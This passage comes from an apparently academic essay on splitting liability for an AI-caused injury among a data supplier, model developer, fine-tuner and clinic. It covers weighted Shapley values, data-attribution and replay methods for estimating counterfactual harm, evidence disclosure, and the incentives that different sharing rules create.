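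### One ratio for every part of the harm

The partnership axiom conflicts more directly with the *Restatement*, because the axiom fixes one ratio between two companies in the same class, while the *Restatement* lets a jury set new percentages for each part of the harm.

Suppose a jury in the clinic case finds the developer and the clinic equally responsible for the 48 that only they caused, so each pays 24. For the last 60, it finds the clinic three times as responsible as the developer, because the clinic had ignored a warning about contaminated records. It charges the clinic 30 and the other three companies 10 each. No positive weights can produce both divisions, because the first requires the developer and the clinic to have equal weights and the second requires the clinic's weight to be three times the developer's.

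Weights can still reproduce the totals. The supplier owes 10, the developer 34, the fine-tuner 10 and the clinic 66, including the 12 it caused alone. Weights of 11, 17, 11 and 27 give exactly these amounts. The theorem about the core guarantees that such weights exist for a game like this one. But they imply a ratio of 17 to 27 between the developer and the clinic, which the jury never found for any part of the harm.

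The difference matters if one part drops out. If an appeal court decides that the contaminated records didn't injure the patient, only the parts of 12 and 48 remain. The developer would then owe 24 under the jury's findings, but about 18.5 under the weights inferred from the totals.

If the weights stand for control, the ratio probably won't stay the same throughout an AI case. In the layered system that Blycha and colleagues describe, different companies hold rights in different layers, from the computers the system runs on to the records of its conduct. In their view, recording a company as the owner of the deployed system doesn't by itself make it responsible for layers it can't control. A clinic that reaches a model through the developer's servers may control who reviews the model's answers but not how the model is trained. The developer may be able to retrain the model without ever seeing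 the clinic's instructions.

Hilbert gives another reason for changing the ratio. If a company strips the safety guardrails from a developer's model, liability should move from the developer towards that company or the user. This is a good argument, but only for harm the guardrails would have stopped. The damage figures already reflect some of this shift without any weights, since stripping the guardrails counts as a fault only in the parts of the harm that it affected. Within those parts, the court might still want a different ratio.

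Supporters of the axiom could answer that the weights should measure the fault in a particular act. In the original clinic case, the developer left one defect in the model and the clinic omitted one review. The same two acts contributed to both the 48 and the 60, so a court would need a reason to judge them differently the second time.

When a company is at fault in several ways, the court can treat each fault as a separate player. Suppose the developer's defect and the clinic's missing review caused one part of the harm, while the developer's late security update and the clinic's weak passwords caused another. The court could weight the first pair 1:1 and the second 1:3, then add up each company's shares. This satisfies the partnership axiom, because the axiom now applies to faults and no pair of faults has two different ratios. It also requires many more damage figures, since four companies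 with two faults each form 15 possible groups of companies but 255 groups of faults. Treating faults separately doesn't help the jury that found 1:1 and 1:3 for the same two acts, unless the court counts ignoring the warning as a separate fault.

The other option is to drop the axiom. Dehez suggests that separate shares for each part may describe judgments better than a single weight for each wrongdoer, because they leave the court more freedom. With four wrongdoers in a sequence, the court can choose only three independent ratios between weights, but six independent shares if it divides each part separately. These divisions stay in the core as long as no dividend is negative, so a court dividing successive injuries would keep the same protection against objections.

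Some limits remain if the court keeps the other four axioms. According to Dehez, when a harm needs additional faults, the percentage charged to a company whose fault was already needed can't rise. Suppose a court charges the clinic 25% of any harm that needs both its own fault and the developer's, but 40% if the harm also needs a database company's fault. If either the database company's fault alone or the other two faults together would have been enough to cause a harm of 100, the clinic's share is 25 − 40 = −15, even though no fault reduces the damage.

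The jury's percentages for the 48 and the 60 satisfy this limit because the clinic pays half of each. Another jury's percentages might not, and the *Restatement* doesn't impose the limit. A court could choose any percentages for any part if it weakened positivity to apply only when no dividend is negative, but it would then have no guarantee of sensible results when faults overlap.

Béal and colleagues set each player's weight equal to what that player would have produced alone, so the weights can change. They illustrate the benefit with farmers who pool their land. If one farmer sells part of a field to another, fixed weights no longer match what each owns, while these weights adjust automatically. However, the rule isn't additive. It also doesn't work in the clinic case, where the supplier, the developer and the fine-tuner would each have caused no damage alone. All three would have a weight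 of zero, and the clinic would pay the whole 120.

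## Can the harm each group would have caused be measured in a real AI system?

Every bill in the clinic case so far came from invented damage figures, but a real court would have to estimate the damage. There are 16 possible worlds, one for each of the fifteen groups that could have been at fault and one in which nobody was, and only one of the 16 happened.

### Sixteen worlds, four models

The 16 worlds require only four models, one of which already exists. The clinic's review comes after the model has answered, so restoring it doesn't change the model. Either correct records or a working filter would have left the fine-tuner with roughly the same clean training data. The four models therefore differ only in whether they have the developer's defect and whether they were trained on contaminated or clean records.

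| Change to the real events | Work needed | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the review | Show reviewers the logged message | Clinic |
| Clean the records | Repeat the fine-tuning | Supplier and fine-tuner |
| Repair the defect | Change the base model, then repeat the fine-tuning | Developer and fine-tuner |
| Clean the records and repair the defect | Both of the above | Supplier, developer and fine-tuner |

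The work would be much harder if the supplier's records had gone into pretraining, the long first stage in which a developer trains a base model on a huge collection of text. The developer would then have to repeat that stage without the records to produce a clean version.

The court needs to know what would have happened if the fine-tuner had been careful. Ablation, which means removing a component and seeing what changes, would instead show what happens without any fine-tuning. An expert could replace the fine-tuned model with its base model in minutes, but the base model has never seen the clinic's records and might fail in other ways.

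### Replaying the incident

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes how to replace one agent in a system of several AI agents and replay what happened. The replay follows the original log until the first turn of the agent being removed. After that, the removed agent gives a fixed baseline output, and the remaining agents generate their messages again with the same random seeds (the numbers from which a computer derives its random choices). The paper presents this method as theory, without experiments. Its baseline can be an agent that does nothing, but a court would substitute the output of a careful component.

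Restoring the clinic's review is simpler, because the replay can stop at the bad message. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) call a bad outcome avoidable if it wouldn't have occurred with a human deciding, and inevitable if it would have. They still hold an AI system and the designer of its flagging mechanism responsible for an inevitable error that the system didn't flag. In the harm game, a missing review adds no harm if a reviewer would have let the message through.

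Reviewers who know that a patient was hurt will probably read more carefully than usual, so a fair test would mix the message in with ordinary ones. If one reviewer in ten missed it, the expected damage if only the clinic had acted properly would be $12,000 instead of zero.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, go further for road accidents because they can use a simulator. They start from the recorded position of every vehicle at a given moment. Some vehicles then take the safest available action while the others repeat what they actually did, and afterwards all of them drive as safely as possible. The probability of a crash is the figure for that group, and they use the Shapley value to divide responsibility. They applied the method to simulated versions of three accidents from US government records.

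The clinic has no such simulator for its patients, so if a careful model would have given vaguer advice, the court would still have to judge whether the patient would have taken the pills.

### Predicting the effect of retraining

The most direct way to find out what clean records would have changed is to fine-tune the model on them and ask the patient's question again. Data attribution methods try to predict the result without retraining. Most of them use influence functions, which work in three steps:

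1. Compute the gradient of the harmful answer, which shows how small changes to the model's parameters would make that answer more or less likely.
2. Compute the same gradient for each training example.
3. Compare the two, correcting for how sharply the training error curves in each direction.

In symbols, the influence of an example is approximately

g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example),

where g is a gradient and H is the matrix that describes the curvature. A high score means that training on the example pushed the model towards the answer.

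To check such scores, researchers retrain models on different subsets of the data and compare the scores' predictions with the results. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) did this in *LoRIF* with GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They measured rank correlation, where 1 means the predictions put the results in exactly the right order and 0 means no relation. The most accurate method reached 0.39 and took 20 hours to score 487 test passages. Their own method reached 0.34 in under five minutes.

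They also removed 50 examples one at a time from a set of 1,024 and repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Their method's estimates had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects.

Li and colleagues considered it infeasible to repeatedly retrain models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, so they instead tested whether one more training step on the top-ranked examples made an answer more likely. This shows that the examples can push a model towards the answer, but not that the answer would have disappeared without them. It is therefore still unknown how well attribution predicts the results of real retraining at that size.

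*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports much better predictions for a smaller model. Its method works backwards through the whole training run to calculate exactly how slightly changing the emphasis on each example would have affected the final answer. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, and removed random sets of 1% of its fine-tuning data. The predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance.

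Each answer studied takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That could be feasible in the clinic case, which involves fine-tuning and one harmful message. If thousands of patients had received bad advice, the compute needed would multiply. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by measuring combinations of answers in each pass, but tests only language models with up to 92 million parameters.

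MAGIC's accuracy also falls as more data is removed, and a supplier's records could make up half of the fine-tuning data. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing examples at random, but a supplier's records are not a random sample. The method also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes, and standard procedures often don't.

Other retraining checks have been narrower. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers planted false facts, for example that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. Removing the ten top-ranked examples for each subject and retraining made the model repeat the falsehoods less often. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports full retraining for only four outputs, with at most 0.6% of the data removed.

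### From attribution scores to damages

A court would still have to convert even an accurate score into a damage figure. Most methods predict loss, which is higher when the model assigns a piece of text a lower probability. If clean records would have raised the total loss on the harmful message by 0.69, they would have halved its probability. The court would then have to estimate how often that message, or another equally dangerous one, would have injured the patient.

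The usual scores also leave out the part of the harm that the weights are supposed to divide. Most methods score each training example separately and add up the scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that this discards interactions between examples. If the damage from two suppliers is always the sum of their separate damages, their joint dividend is zero and their weights have no effect.

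When either supplier's data alone would have been enough to cause the harm, each supplier scores close to zero. Adding the scores then wrongly predicts that removing both suppliers' data would have changed almost nothing.

Adding scores can also hide differences within one supplier's data. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a total near zero can mean either that no example mattered or that large effects cancelled out. A supplier with many good records and a few dangerous ones could therefore look harmless. Grouping the examples and adjusting each group's contribution improved the estimates, but Choi and colleagues tested only small models and compared the results with a mathematical approximation of retraining.

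For the same reason, it matters whether the court removes the supplier's records or corrects them. The clinic case compares contaminated records with correct ones, so an estimate would have to subtract each wrong record's influence and add the corrected version's influence.

It can also be hard to trace an error that many documents repeat. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. When one document taught each fact, a widely used method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%. Simple keyword search did well throughout. Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging over whole documents when only a few words matter. Focusing the calculation on those words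 raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and dataset.

The choice of what to measure also matters. In one set of results in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), a method for finding the responsible examples scored 0.095 when it measured the loss on the whole response, slightly worse than the 0.105 for random guessing. It scored 0.296 when it measured the margin by which the model preferred its answer. An expert in the clinic case should therefore measure the wrong dose itself rather than the whole message containing it.

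Developers could avoid much of this estimation by building models from which each data source can be removed. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, build image generators from a shared base model and a separate component for each data source. Deleting a source's component gives exactly the model that the same procedure would have built without that source. When a prompt needed two sources, their best version used both in up to 64% of images, compared with at most 26% for other designs with the same guarantee. The method works only for models built this way from the start, and it removes sources instead of correcting them. Still, a fine-tuner with several data suppliers could keep a separate component for each and later show what each supplier's data had changed.

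### Finding the component that failed

Researchers have also tried to trace failures in teams of AI agents from the transcripts alone. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the *mistake step* as the earliest step whose error makes the system fail. The dataset described in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with one such step.

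Researchers measure how often a method finds the agent responsible for a failure and how often it finds the responsible step, as in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). Finding the agent is easier because an agent may act many times, and a method that picks any of its steps still identifies the right agent. In the experiments in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every method was markedly less accurate at finding the step than the agent.

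A court dividing damages among companies cares more about which agent made the mistake than about the step where it happened, but it needs the step to know where a replay should start. If an expert corrects the wrong step, the replay will make it look as if careful conduct would have made no difference.

Identifying a single mistake step also fits the harm game poorly. In the clinic case, the last 60 of the harm required four faults, and the earliest was the supplier's. A method that correctly identified the supplier would still not show that each of the other three companies could have prevented that part of the harm. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a better format because it allows several failure-inducing steps in one run. Models must also give an ideal action for each step, which could help an expert choose what to substitute in a replay.

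Hu and colleagues connect failures to companies through warning signs. Their monitor estimated a failure risk of 51% for runs in which an agent had entered a badly aimed search, and 43% for runs in which it had gone to an outside search engine. They link the badly aimed search to the developer of the agent's search skill, and the use of an outside search engine to the platform operator. But these percentages describe how often similar runs fail, not how often the runs would have failed if the developer or the operator had set better limits.

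### The same question, a different answer

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so asking the patient's question again may produce a safe answer. v(S) then becomes the expected damage, which is the probability that the group's faults lead to the injury multiplied by the damages for it.

Suppose only the developer and the clinic are at fault. In 1,000 replays without human review, the defective model gives the dangerous advice 300 times and a repaired model gives it 100 times. If the advice always causes damage of 120, expected damage is 36 with both companies at fault and 12 with only the clinic at fault.

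But the patient was injured and is owed 120. If the court scales both figures up in proportion, v(P) = 40 and v(M, P) = 120. With equal weights, the clinic pays 80 and the developer pays 40.

A court that asks what probably happened in this one case reaches a different result. If the defect never prevented an injury, two thirds of the injuries wouldn't have happened with the repaired model, so the defect was probably necessary for this injury. If the court treats that as proved, v(P) = 0 and each company pays 60.

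If the repaired model had given the dangerous advice 160 times instead of 100, the chance that the defect was necessary would be 47%. The developer would then pay nothing under the all-or-nothing approach but 28 under expected damage. The judges in *Webb* faced the same choice when they replaced a 40% chance of avoiding the amputation with a finding about what Mrs Webb would probably have done.

Expected damage gives the right totals over many similar patients, and small changes in the evidence change the bills only slightly. But it doesn't show what would have happened to this patient. Replaying the incident with the original random seed doesn't show that either, because once the repaired model chooses a different word, the same random numbers apply to a different text.

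Training is partly random too. Ilyas and Engstrom note that most attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. Their method fixes every random choice and predicts how one specific model would have changed, which is closer to the court's question. *GUDA* (2026), which approximates removing a group's data, likewise compares models trained with and without that data and does not identify causes in an individual case.

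Measuring a rare harm takes many replays. If the defective model gives the dangerous advice three times in 10,000 and the repaired model once in 10,000, replaying each 10,000 times would produce about four bad answers in total, which is too few to tell the models apart reliably.

### How errors reach the bills

A company's share is an average of its marginal contributions,

v(S with the company) − v(S),

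over the groups S that it might join. If every damage figure is wrong by at most e, each difference is wrong by at most 2e. An average of such differences can't be wrong by more than 2e either. This holds for any weights, for the dual weighted values and for any number of companies.

In the clinic case, an error of at most 10 in each figure means an error of at most 20 in each bill. The limit is lower if we account for the two figures the court already knows, 120 for all four companies and zero for none. With equal weights, a company arrives first in a quarter of the orders and last in another quarter. In those orders, only one of the two figures used to calculate the harm it adds can be wrong, so the limit falls to 15. If the supplier's estimated bill is 15, the court would know only that the correct bill lies between 0 and 30. The clinic's correct bill would lie between 36 and 66.

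Actual errors will often change the bills by less than the limit allows. Suppose the court estimates that the defective model would have caused damage of 60 after training on clean records, but the correct figure is 80. This mistake changes the damage figures for three groups. The correct bills are 10 for the supplier, 44 for the developer, 10 for the fine-tuner and 56 for the clinic, so an error of 20 has moved each bill by 5. If the reviewers' one-in-ten miss rate changes only the figure for the case where the clinic alone acted properly, the clinic's bill falls by 3 and each of the others rises by 1.

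The same limit is much less reassuring when shares are small. In the earlier example with 97 suppliers, 100 companies split the last 60 equally, paying 0.6 each. An error of 1 in each damage figure could change a company's bill by up to 2, more than three times that 0.6 share.

### When there are too many groups to test

Twenty companies can form more than a million groups, too many to estimate the harm for each, so the usual solution is to sample. A computer draws a random order of the companies, using the weights if they are unequal, and an expert estimates the damage as each company's fault is added in that order. Over many orders, the average damage that a company's fault adds approaches that company's share.

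In the clinic case with equal weights, the clinic's marginal contribution is 12 in half of the orders, 60 in a quarter and 120 in a quarter. Averaging its contribution over 100 random orders would typically miss the correct share of 51 by about 4.4, and averaging over 1,000 orders would miss it by about 1.4. With only 16 worlds, calculating the shares exactly is better.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the shares from fewer samples. The method uses an initial sample to fit a simple formula that approximates the damage figures, for example by giving each company a fixed contribution. It calculates the shares for that formula directly and uses further samples only to correct for the formula's error. The theory applies when the number of sampled groups grows somewhat faster than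 the number of companies, so the number of samples need not double with each added company.

With 97 suppliers, that would still require hundreds of retrained models. Liu and colleagues also assume that the figure for each sampled group is exact. More sampling doesn't help if every estimate relies on the same mistaken assumption about how often reviewers miss a bad message.

### Who holds the evidence

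The clinic has the conversation logs, the fine-tuner has its training set and settings, the developer has the base model, and the supplier has the original records. The patient has almost none of this, and neither does a company that has paid her and wants the others to contribute.

Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary logs are too coarse to show who caused what. They propose that companies document how their components depend on one another, keep structured records of each step, and test new combinations of components before running them. They acknowledge that these requirements favour companies with more resources, but argue that distrust holds back AI agents more than the cost of records does. That argument doesn't help a small fine-tuner that can't afford the system. For the clinic case, a shorter list would provide much of what is needed: the message log with the exact model version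 and settings, the training records labelled by supplier, the random seeds, and a saved copy of the base model.

Article 9 of the EU's Product Liability Directive lets a claimant who makes a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes under Article 10 that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

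These rules help establish liability, but they don't provide the figures of 12, 60 and 120 needed to divide it. Contribution claims also fall under national law, so a company that has paid the patient may have to rely on national procedure to get the other companies' records.

A company can reduce what it owes by withholding evidence. Suppose the fine-tuner deletes its training set, so the court finds no proof that the contaminated records made the injury worse. The court would then treat the developer's and the clinic's faults as enough to cause the whole 120. With equal weights, the fine-tuner and the supplier would each pay nothing instead of 15, while the developer would pay 54 instead of 39 and the clinic 66 instead of 51.

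A court could discourage companies from destroying evidence by assuming the figure least favourable to the company that did so. If experts think the contaminated records added between 40 and 80, the court could use 80, which would raise the fine-tuner's bill to 20. But the supplier's bill would also rise to 20, although the supplier had withheld nothing. To avoid that, the court could leave the supplier's bill at 15 and charge the fine-tuner 25.

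## Would these shares make the companies take the right care?

A sharing rule can affect what companies do before anybody is hurt, because a company that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to prevent it. Economists look for the level of care that minimizes the sum of precaution costs and expected harm. A rule that divides liability fairly after an injury can still leave companies spending too little on prevention.

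Ferey and Dehez designed their rule for fairness after the event, and they admit that it need not minimise total cost. They note that with two successive wrongdoers, the best incentives may require the first to pay for all the damage and the second to pay again for the part it added. Together the wrongdoers would then pay for more harm than they had caused, and the victim would receive too much unless the law separated what wrongdoers pay from what victims get. As a compromise, Ferey and Dehez suggest choosing the division in the core that gives the best incentives. If the faults were jointly necessary, every division is in the core and the court can choose any of them. The suggestion doesn't help if any one fault would have been enough, because the core is then empty.

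### A precaution that costs more than half the damage

Suppose companies A and B each supply part of an AI system, which will cause damage of 100 unless at least one of them corrects its part. The correction would cost A 60 and B 200. Both companies are strictly liable. Since 60 is less than 100, A ought to act.

With equal weights, each company expects to pay 50. A won't spend 60 to save 50, and B certainly won't spend 200, so the damage occurs. If A's weight is 70 and B's is 30, A saves 70 by spending 60, and it acts. In general, A acts if

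D × w(A) / [w(A) + w(B)] > c(A),

where D is the damage and c(A) is the cost of A's precaution. Here, any share above 60% is enough.

Weights chosen for other reasons can leave the companies without enough incentive to take care. If A made an honest mistake and B ignored several warnings, a judge might set weights of 1 and 3 to reflect blame. A would then expect to pay 25 and would do nothing. Weights based on control would be equal, because either company could have prevented all the damage, and again neither would act. The court has to choose between shares that fit the companies' conduct and shares that would have prevented the harm.

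The conflict is much milder when precautions are cheap. In the earlier example, the fine-tuner's $500 filter would have prevented $60,000 of the harm to the clinic's patient. The fine-tuner has a reason to run the filter if it would otherwise expect to pay more than $500, which is less than 1% of that harm. Almost any positive weight would make its share that large, so the court can base the weights on blame. A company needs a large weight only when its precaution costs nearly as much as the harm it prevents.

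### Why strictly liable companies can't all face the full loss

Each company can often reduce a shared harm a little further by spending a little more. It will spend the right amount only if it has to pay for all of the harm that its extra spending could prevent. Two companies would then pay twice the damage in total, but the weighted Shapley shares add up to the damage only once.

The economist Bengt Holmström described this obstacle in 1982 for teams whose members divide exactly what they produce. If nobody can observe how hard each member works, no division gives every member the full value of their extra effort. In liability cases, the problem affects only the shared parts of the harm. The clinic already faces the full cost of the 12 it would have caused alone.

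Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021), in *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, give an example with two polluting firms. If the firms invest x and y in safety, the harm is

500 × e^(−0.1(x + y)),

and the first firm's investment costs it 10 × e^(0.1x), with the same formula for the second. The total cost is lowest when each invests 13.04. If each pays half the harm, however, each invests only 10.73, and the harm is 58 instead of 37.

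Unequal shares don't solve this. If the first firm paid 70% of the harm and the second 30%, the same formulas give investments of about 14.7 and 6.2. The first firm would invest more than before, but the second would cut back so much that the harm would rise to 62. Motivating one company was enough in the example with A and B, but here both need to act.

### When only careless companies pay

Under a negligence rule, a company that meets the standard of care pays nothing. In the example with A and B, a court that weighed costs against harm would require A's precaution, which costs 60 and prevents damage of 100, but not B's. If A skipped its precaution, it alone would be negligent and would owe the full 100, so it would spend the 60 whatever the weights were.

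Steven Shavell, and separately William Landes and Richard Posner, argued in 1980 that liability can also lead a group of companies to take care. A company that expects the others to be careful would have to pay for all the harm its own carelessness caused, so it prefers to be careful. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, show that a worse outcome can also be stable if the court uses the but-for test. In their example, two firms can each spend 49 to avoid polluting a river. One polluter would kill 70 fish and two would kill 100, with each fish worth 1. If both pollute, each owes only 30 under the but-for test, because the other would have killed 70 fish anyway, so neither will spend 49 to avoid polluting.

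With equal Shapley shares, each polluter owes (70 + 30)/2 = 50, which is just enough to make it stop. Lando and Schweizer prove more generally that no wasteful outcome is stable if careful companies pay nothing and the careless ones together pay for at least the harm that carelessness added.

The proof supposes that some companies are careless and none wants to change. Each could switch to proper care and owe nothing. Since it doesn't, its precautions and damages must cost it no more than proper care would. The same is then true of the totals: all the companies' precautions and damages cost no more than proper care by everybody. The damages cover all the added harm, so the outcome also costs society no more than proper care would. The court set the standard of care where the total cost is lowest, so the outcome can't be wasteful.

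Lando and Schweizer apply this to the ordinary Shapley value, but their argument doesn't require equal weights. Under any weighted Shapley value, a careful company is a dummy player and pays nothing, and the shares still add up to the damage. With weights of 2 and 1, for example, the two polluters would owe 43.3 and 56.7. The firm with the larger weight pays less because the harm is partly overdetermined. The firm that owes 56.7 would rather spend 49 to stop polluting. The other would then owe 70 as the only polluter, so it would stop too. Under these conditions, a court could base the weights on blame without weakening any company's incentive to be careful.

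The result also covers some quite different rules, including two that Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz considered when they studied how polluters shared clean-up costs under the Superfund law. In Lando and Schweizer's example of these two rules, firms cause harm of 1,600, when careful firms would have caused 400. The careless firms owe the whole 1,600 under one rule and only the extra 1,200 under the other. Either sum covers the harm that carelessness added, so both rules meet the condition.

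But the assumptions are demanding. The court must set the right standard and see whether each company met it, and the companies must be able to pay. The companies must also choose their precautions at the same time, but a clinic can often watch how a model behaves before deciding whether to keep its human review. And if courts require only a warning even when a repair would be worth its cost, a developer can issue the warning and leave the defect in place.

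A negligence rule also gives careful companies no reason to limit how widely they use a risky system, since they don't pay for accidents that happen despite their care. For this reason, Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, would make developers strictly liable, along with "backend operators" such as the companies that provide a self-driving car's data, cloud and navigation services. "Frontend operators", who decide when and how to use a system, would usually pay only if they were at fault. This fault rule would apply to a clinic unless its use of AI was exceptionally dangerous and it had substantial control over the system.

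Li and colleagues object to a 2020 European Parliament proposal that would have divided liability among operators by their degree of control. They also object to looking for the single party that can avoid the harm most cheaply, because a frontend operator's control doesn't make a backend operator's precautions less useful. This is a good reason not to put all the liability on one company. But if several strictly liable companies share liability for one harm, they face the problem Holmström described. Li and colleagues don't propose a formula for the shares, and they leave open whether liability should be separate or joint.

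### Developers, operators and hallucinations

Harm from an AI hallucination, a plausible but false answer, often requires two failures. The developer's system produces the false answer, and the operator relies on it without catching the error. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this situation with one developer and one operator, such as a hospital deciding whether to perform risky surgery. The hospital can't observe how much the developer invests in reliability. It can pay to check the system's answer, but a check doesn't catch every hallucination.

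If the hospital is liable for all the harm, it checks the system's advice whenever checking is worthwhile. But the developer invests nothing in improving the system, because customers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the hospital may follow the system's advice without checking it. Developer liability can also make the hospital too cautious. If the hospital cares about its reputation and knows it wouldn't check, it may not use the system at all.

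De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can be better than developer liability only if it leads to worthwhile checks, and that developer liability is better once the technology is reliable enough. In one of their numerical examples, an operation is worth 4 to the hospital but has a 30% chance of causing a harm of 20 to the patient and a reputational loss of 4 to the hospital. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Their formulas then imply that operator liability is better if the system, before any further investment, is free of hallucinations between about 14% and 65% of the time, and that developer liability is better above 65%.

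They discuss shared liability only briefly and don't calculate the best split. A larger share for the operator improves its checking and its choice of when to act, but reduces the developer's investment. Because the harm needs both failures, a weighted Shapley division would split liability in proportion to the two companies' weights.

In this illustration, a court that chose equal weights as a compromise could lose the hospital's checks without getting the developer's full investment. The formulas imply that a hospital paying for half the harm would never check, however reliable the system was, and that the developer would have only half its incentive to invest. If the hospital paid for 60% of the harm, it would check when it expected the system to be reliable between about 6% and 61% of the time.

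Another option is to hold the developer liable if the hospital checked the answer, and the hospital liable if it didn't. De Chiara and colleagues find that this encourages checking but can lead to too much of it, because the hospital may check only to pass liability to the developer. If the system is so reliable that the hospital skips the check despite this rule, the developer escapes liability and has no reason to improve the system further. Courts would also need evidence of whether the hospital checked, and sometimes of what it found.

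### A laboratory test of two sharing rules

Garcia and colleagues tested how people respond to shared liability in an experiment with 240 participants in Strasbourg. In each of 20 rounds, pairs of participants played the two polluting firms and chose how much to invest in safety, from 0 to 23. Each was strictly liable for half the harm but couldn't lose more than their assets. The six treatments combined two liability rules (several, and joint and several) with three pairs of asset levels.

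| Assets (richer, poorer) | Rule | Predicted investments | Average investments | Average harm | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 20 | Joint and several | 19.6, 0 | 15.9, 3.1 | 104 | 162 |
| 120, 20 | Several | 16.1, 0 | 15.5, 0.9 | 108 | 171 |
| 120, 55 | Joint and several | 10.7, 10.7 | 13.1, 9.0 | 62 | 248 |
| 120, 55 | Several | 10.7, 10.7 | 12.6, 7.8 | 78 | 236 |
| 80, 20 | Joint and several | 0, 0 | 2.1, 0.6 | 423 | −149 |
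| 80, 20 | Several | 0, 0 | 3.4, 1.4 | 394 | −123 |

When only the richer firm could pay its half, several liability produced higher welfare than joint and several liability. Theory predicted the opposite, because under joint and several liability the richer firm should invest more to avoid covering the other's debt, but the richer participants invested about the same under both rules. When both firms could pay, joint and several liability did better, although in theory the rules should have been equivalent. Garcia and colleagues conclude that the default rule should depend on how well funded the firms in an industry are.

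The two treatments in which neither firm could pay are weak evidence for several liability. By the last round, neither role invested more than 0.2 on average under either rule, so the difference in welfare came from earlier rounds. The experiment also didn't test how people respond to weights, because the split was always equal. And the harm was certain to occur, unlike most AI accidents. The results do support the prediction that firms with few assets take little care. The poorer participants invested 8 to 9 on average when they had assets of 55, but only 1 to 3 when they had 20 and faced the same richer partner.

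### Companies that can't pay and companies that promise to

No choice of weights will make a company take care if it has too little to lose. Suppose A's share is 70%, which should make it spend 60 on prevention, but its assets are only 40. It can lose at most 40, so it won't spend 60 even if the court raises its share to 100%. Joint and several liability would compensate the victim if B could pay, but it wouldn't prevent the harm, because B's precaution costs 200.

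European policy papers have proposed compulsory insurance, which would provide money for victims. Li and colleagues consider it an open question whether such insurance is justified for risks this new. The insurance would do little to prevent harm unless the insurer could observe A's precautions and charge A less for taking them.

Another response is to make the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2005 analysis by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, in which holding only users liable works well if they can pay and can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. If users can't pay in full, making the manufacturer cover the shortfall may be better. In the clinic case, this would give the developer a stronger reason to repair its model when its customers are small clinics with few assets.

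Companies can also shift their shares through an indemnity clause, in which one company promises to cover another's liability. Such a clause can undo the incentives that a court chose the weights to create. If B promises to pay A's share of 70, A no longer has a reason to spend 60 on prevention.

Contracts can also correct weights that give poor incentives. With equal shares, a precaution that costs A 60 would save A and B 50 each, so B could pay A between 10 and 50 to take it, and both would gain. If companies could always make such bargains, the weights would affect who paid for prevention but not whether it happened. Li and colleagues doubt that AI companies can do this reliably, because the companies hold different information about the system. In a long supply chain, A and B might not know of each other.

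An indemnity can improve incentives when the company that gives it can also reduce the risk. Microsoft announced in 2023 that it would protect paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI software generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that this could encourage customers to adopt the software and commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement. By the logic of their model, though, it also gives customers less reason to check what the software produces. A clause in which customers indemnify the developer would have the opposite effects. A court that raises a developer's weight to encourage repairs should therefore find out whether the developer's standard terms make its customers pay instead.

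## How does the rule compare with other ways of dividing the damages?

A court in the clinic case could ignore game theory and divide the $120,000 equally. It could also ask a jury for percentages and apply them to the whole sum in one step. Suppose the jury finds the data supplier 10% responsible, the developer 20%, the fine-tuner 30% and the clinic 40%. Those are the same proportions as the earlier weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the bills differ (in thousands of dollars):

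| Rule | Supplier | Developer | Fine-tuner | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| One-step percentages | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| Weighted Shapley value | 6 | 28 | 18 | 68 |

### Equal shares and one-step percentages

Equal division requires only a list of the liable companies, so it ignores how much harm each fault added. The supplier and the fine-tuner together pay 60, which is all the harm their faults added. In effect, the developer and the clinic pay nothing towards that added harm, although it would not have happened without their faults too. If the contaminated records had added only 40, the damage would have been 100 and each company would have paid 25. The supplier and the fine-tuner would then have paid 50 together, which is more than the 40 their faults added.

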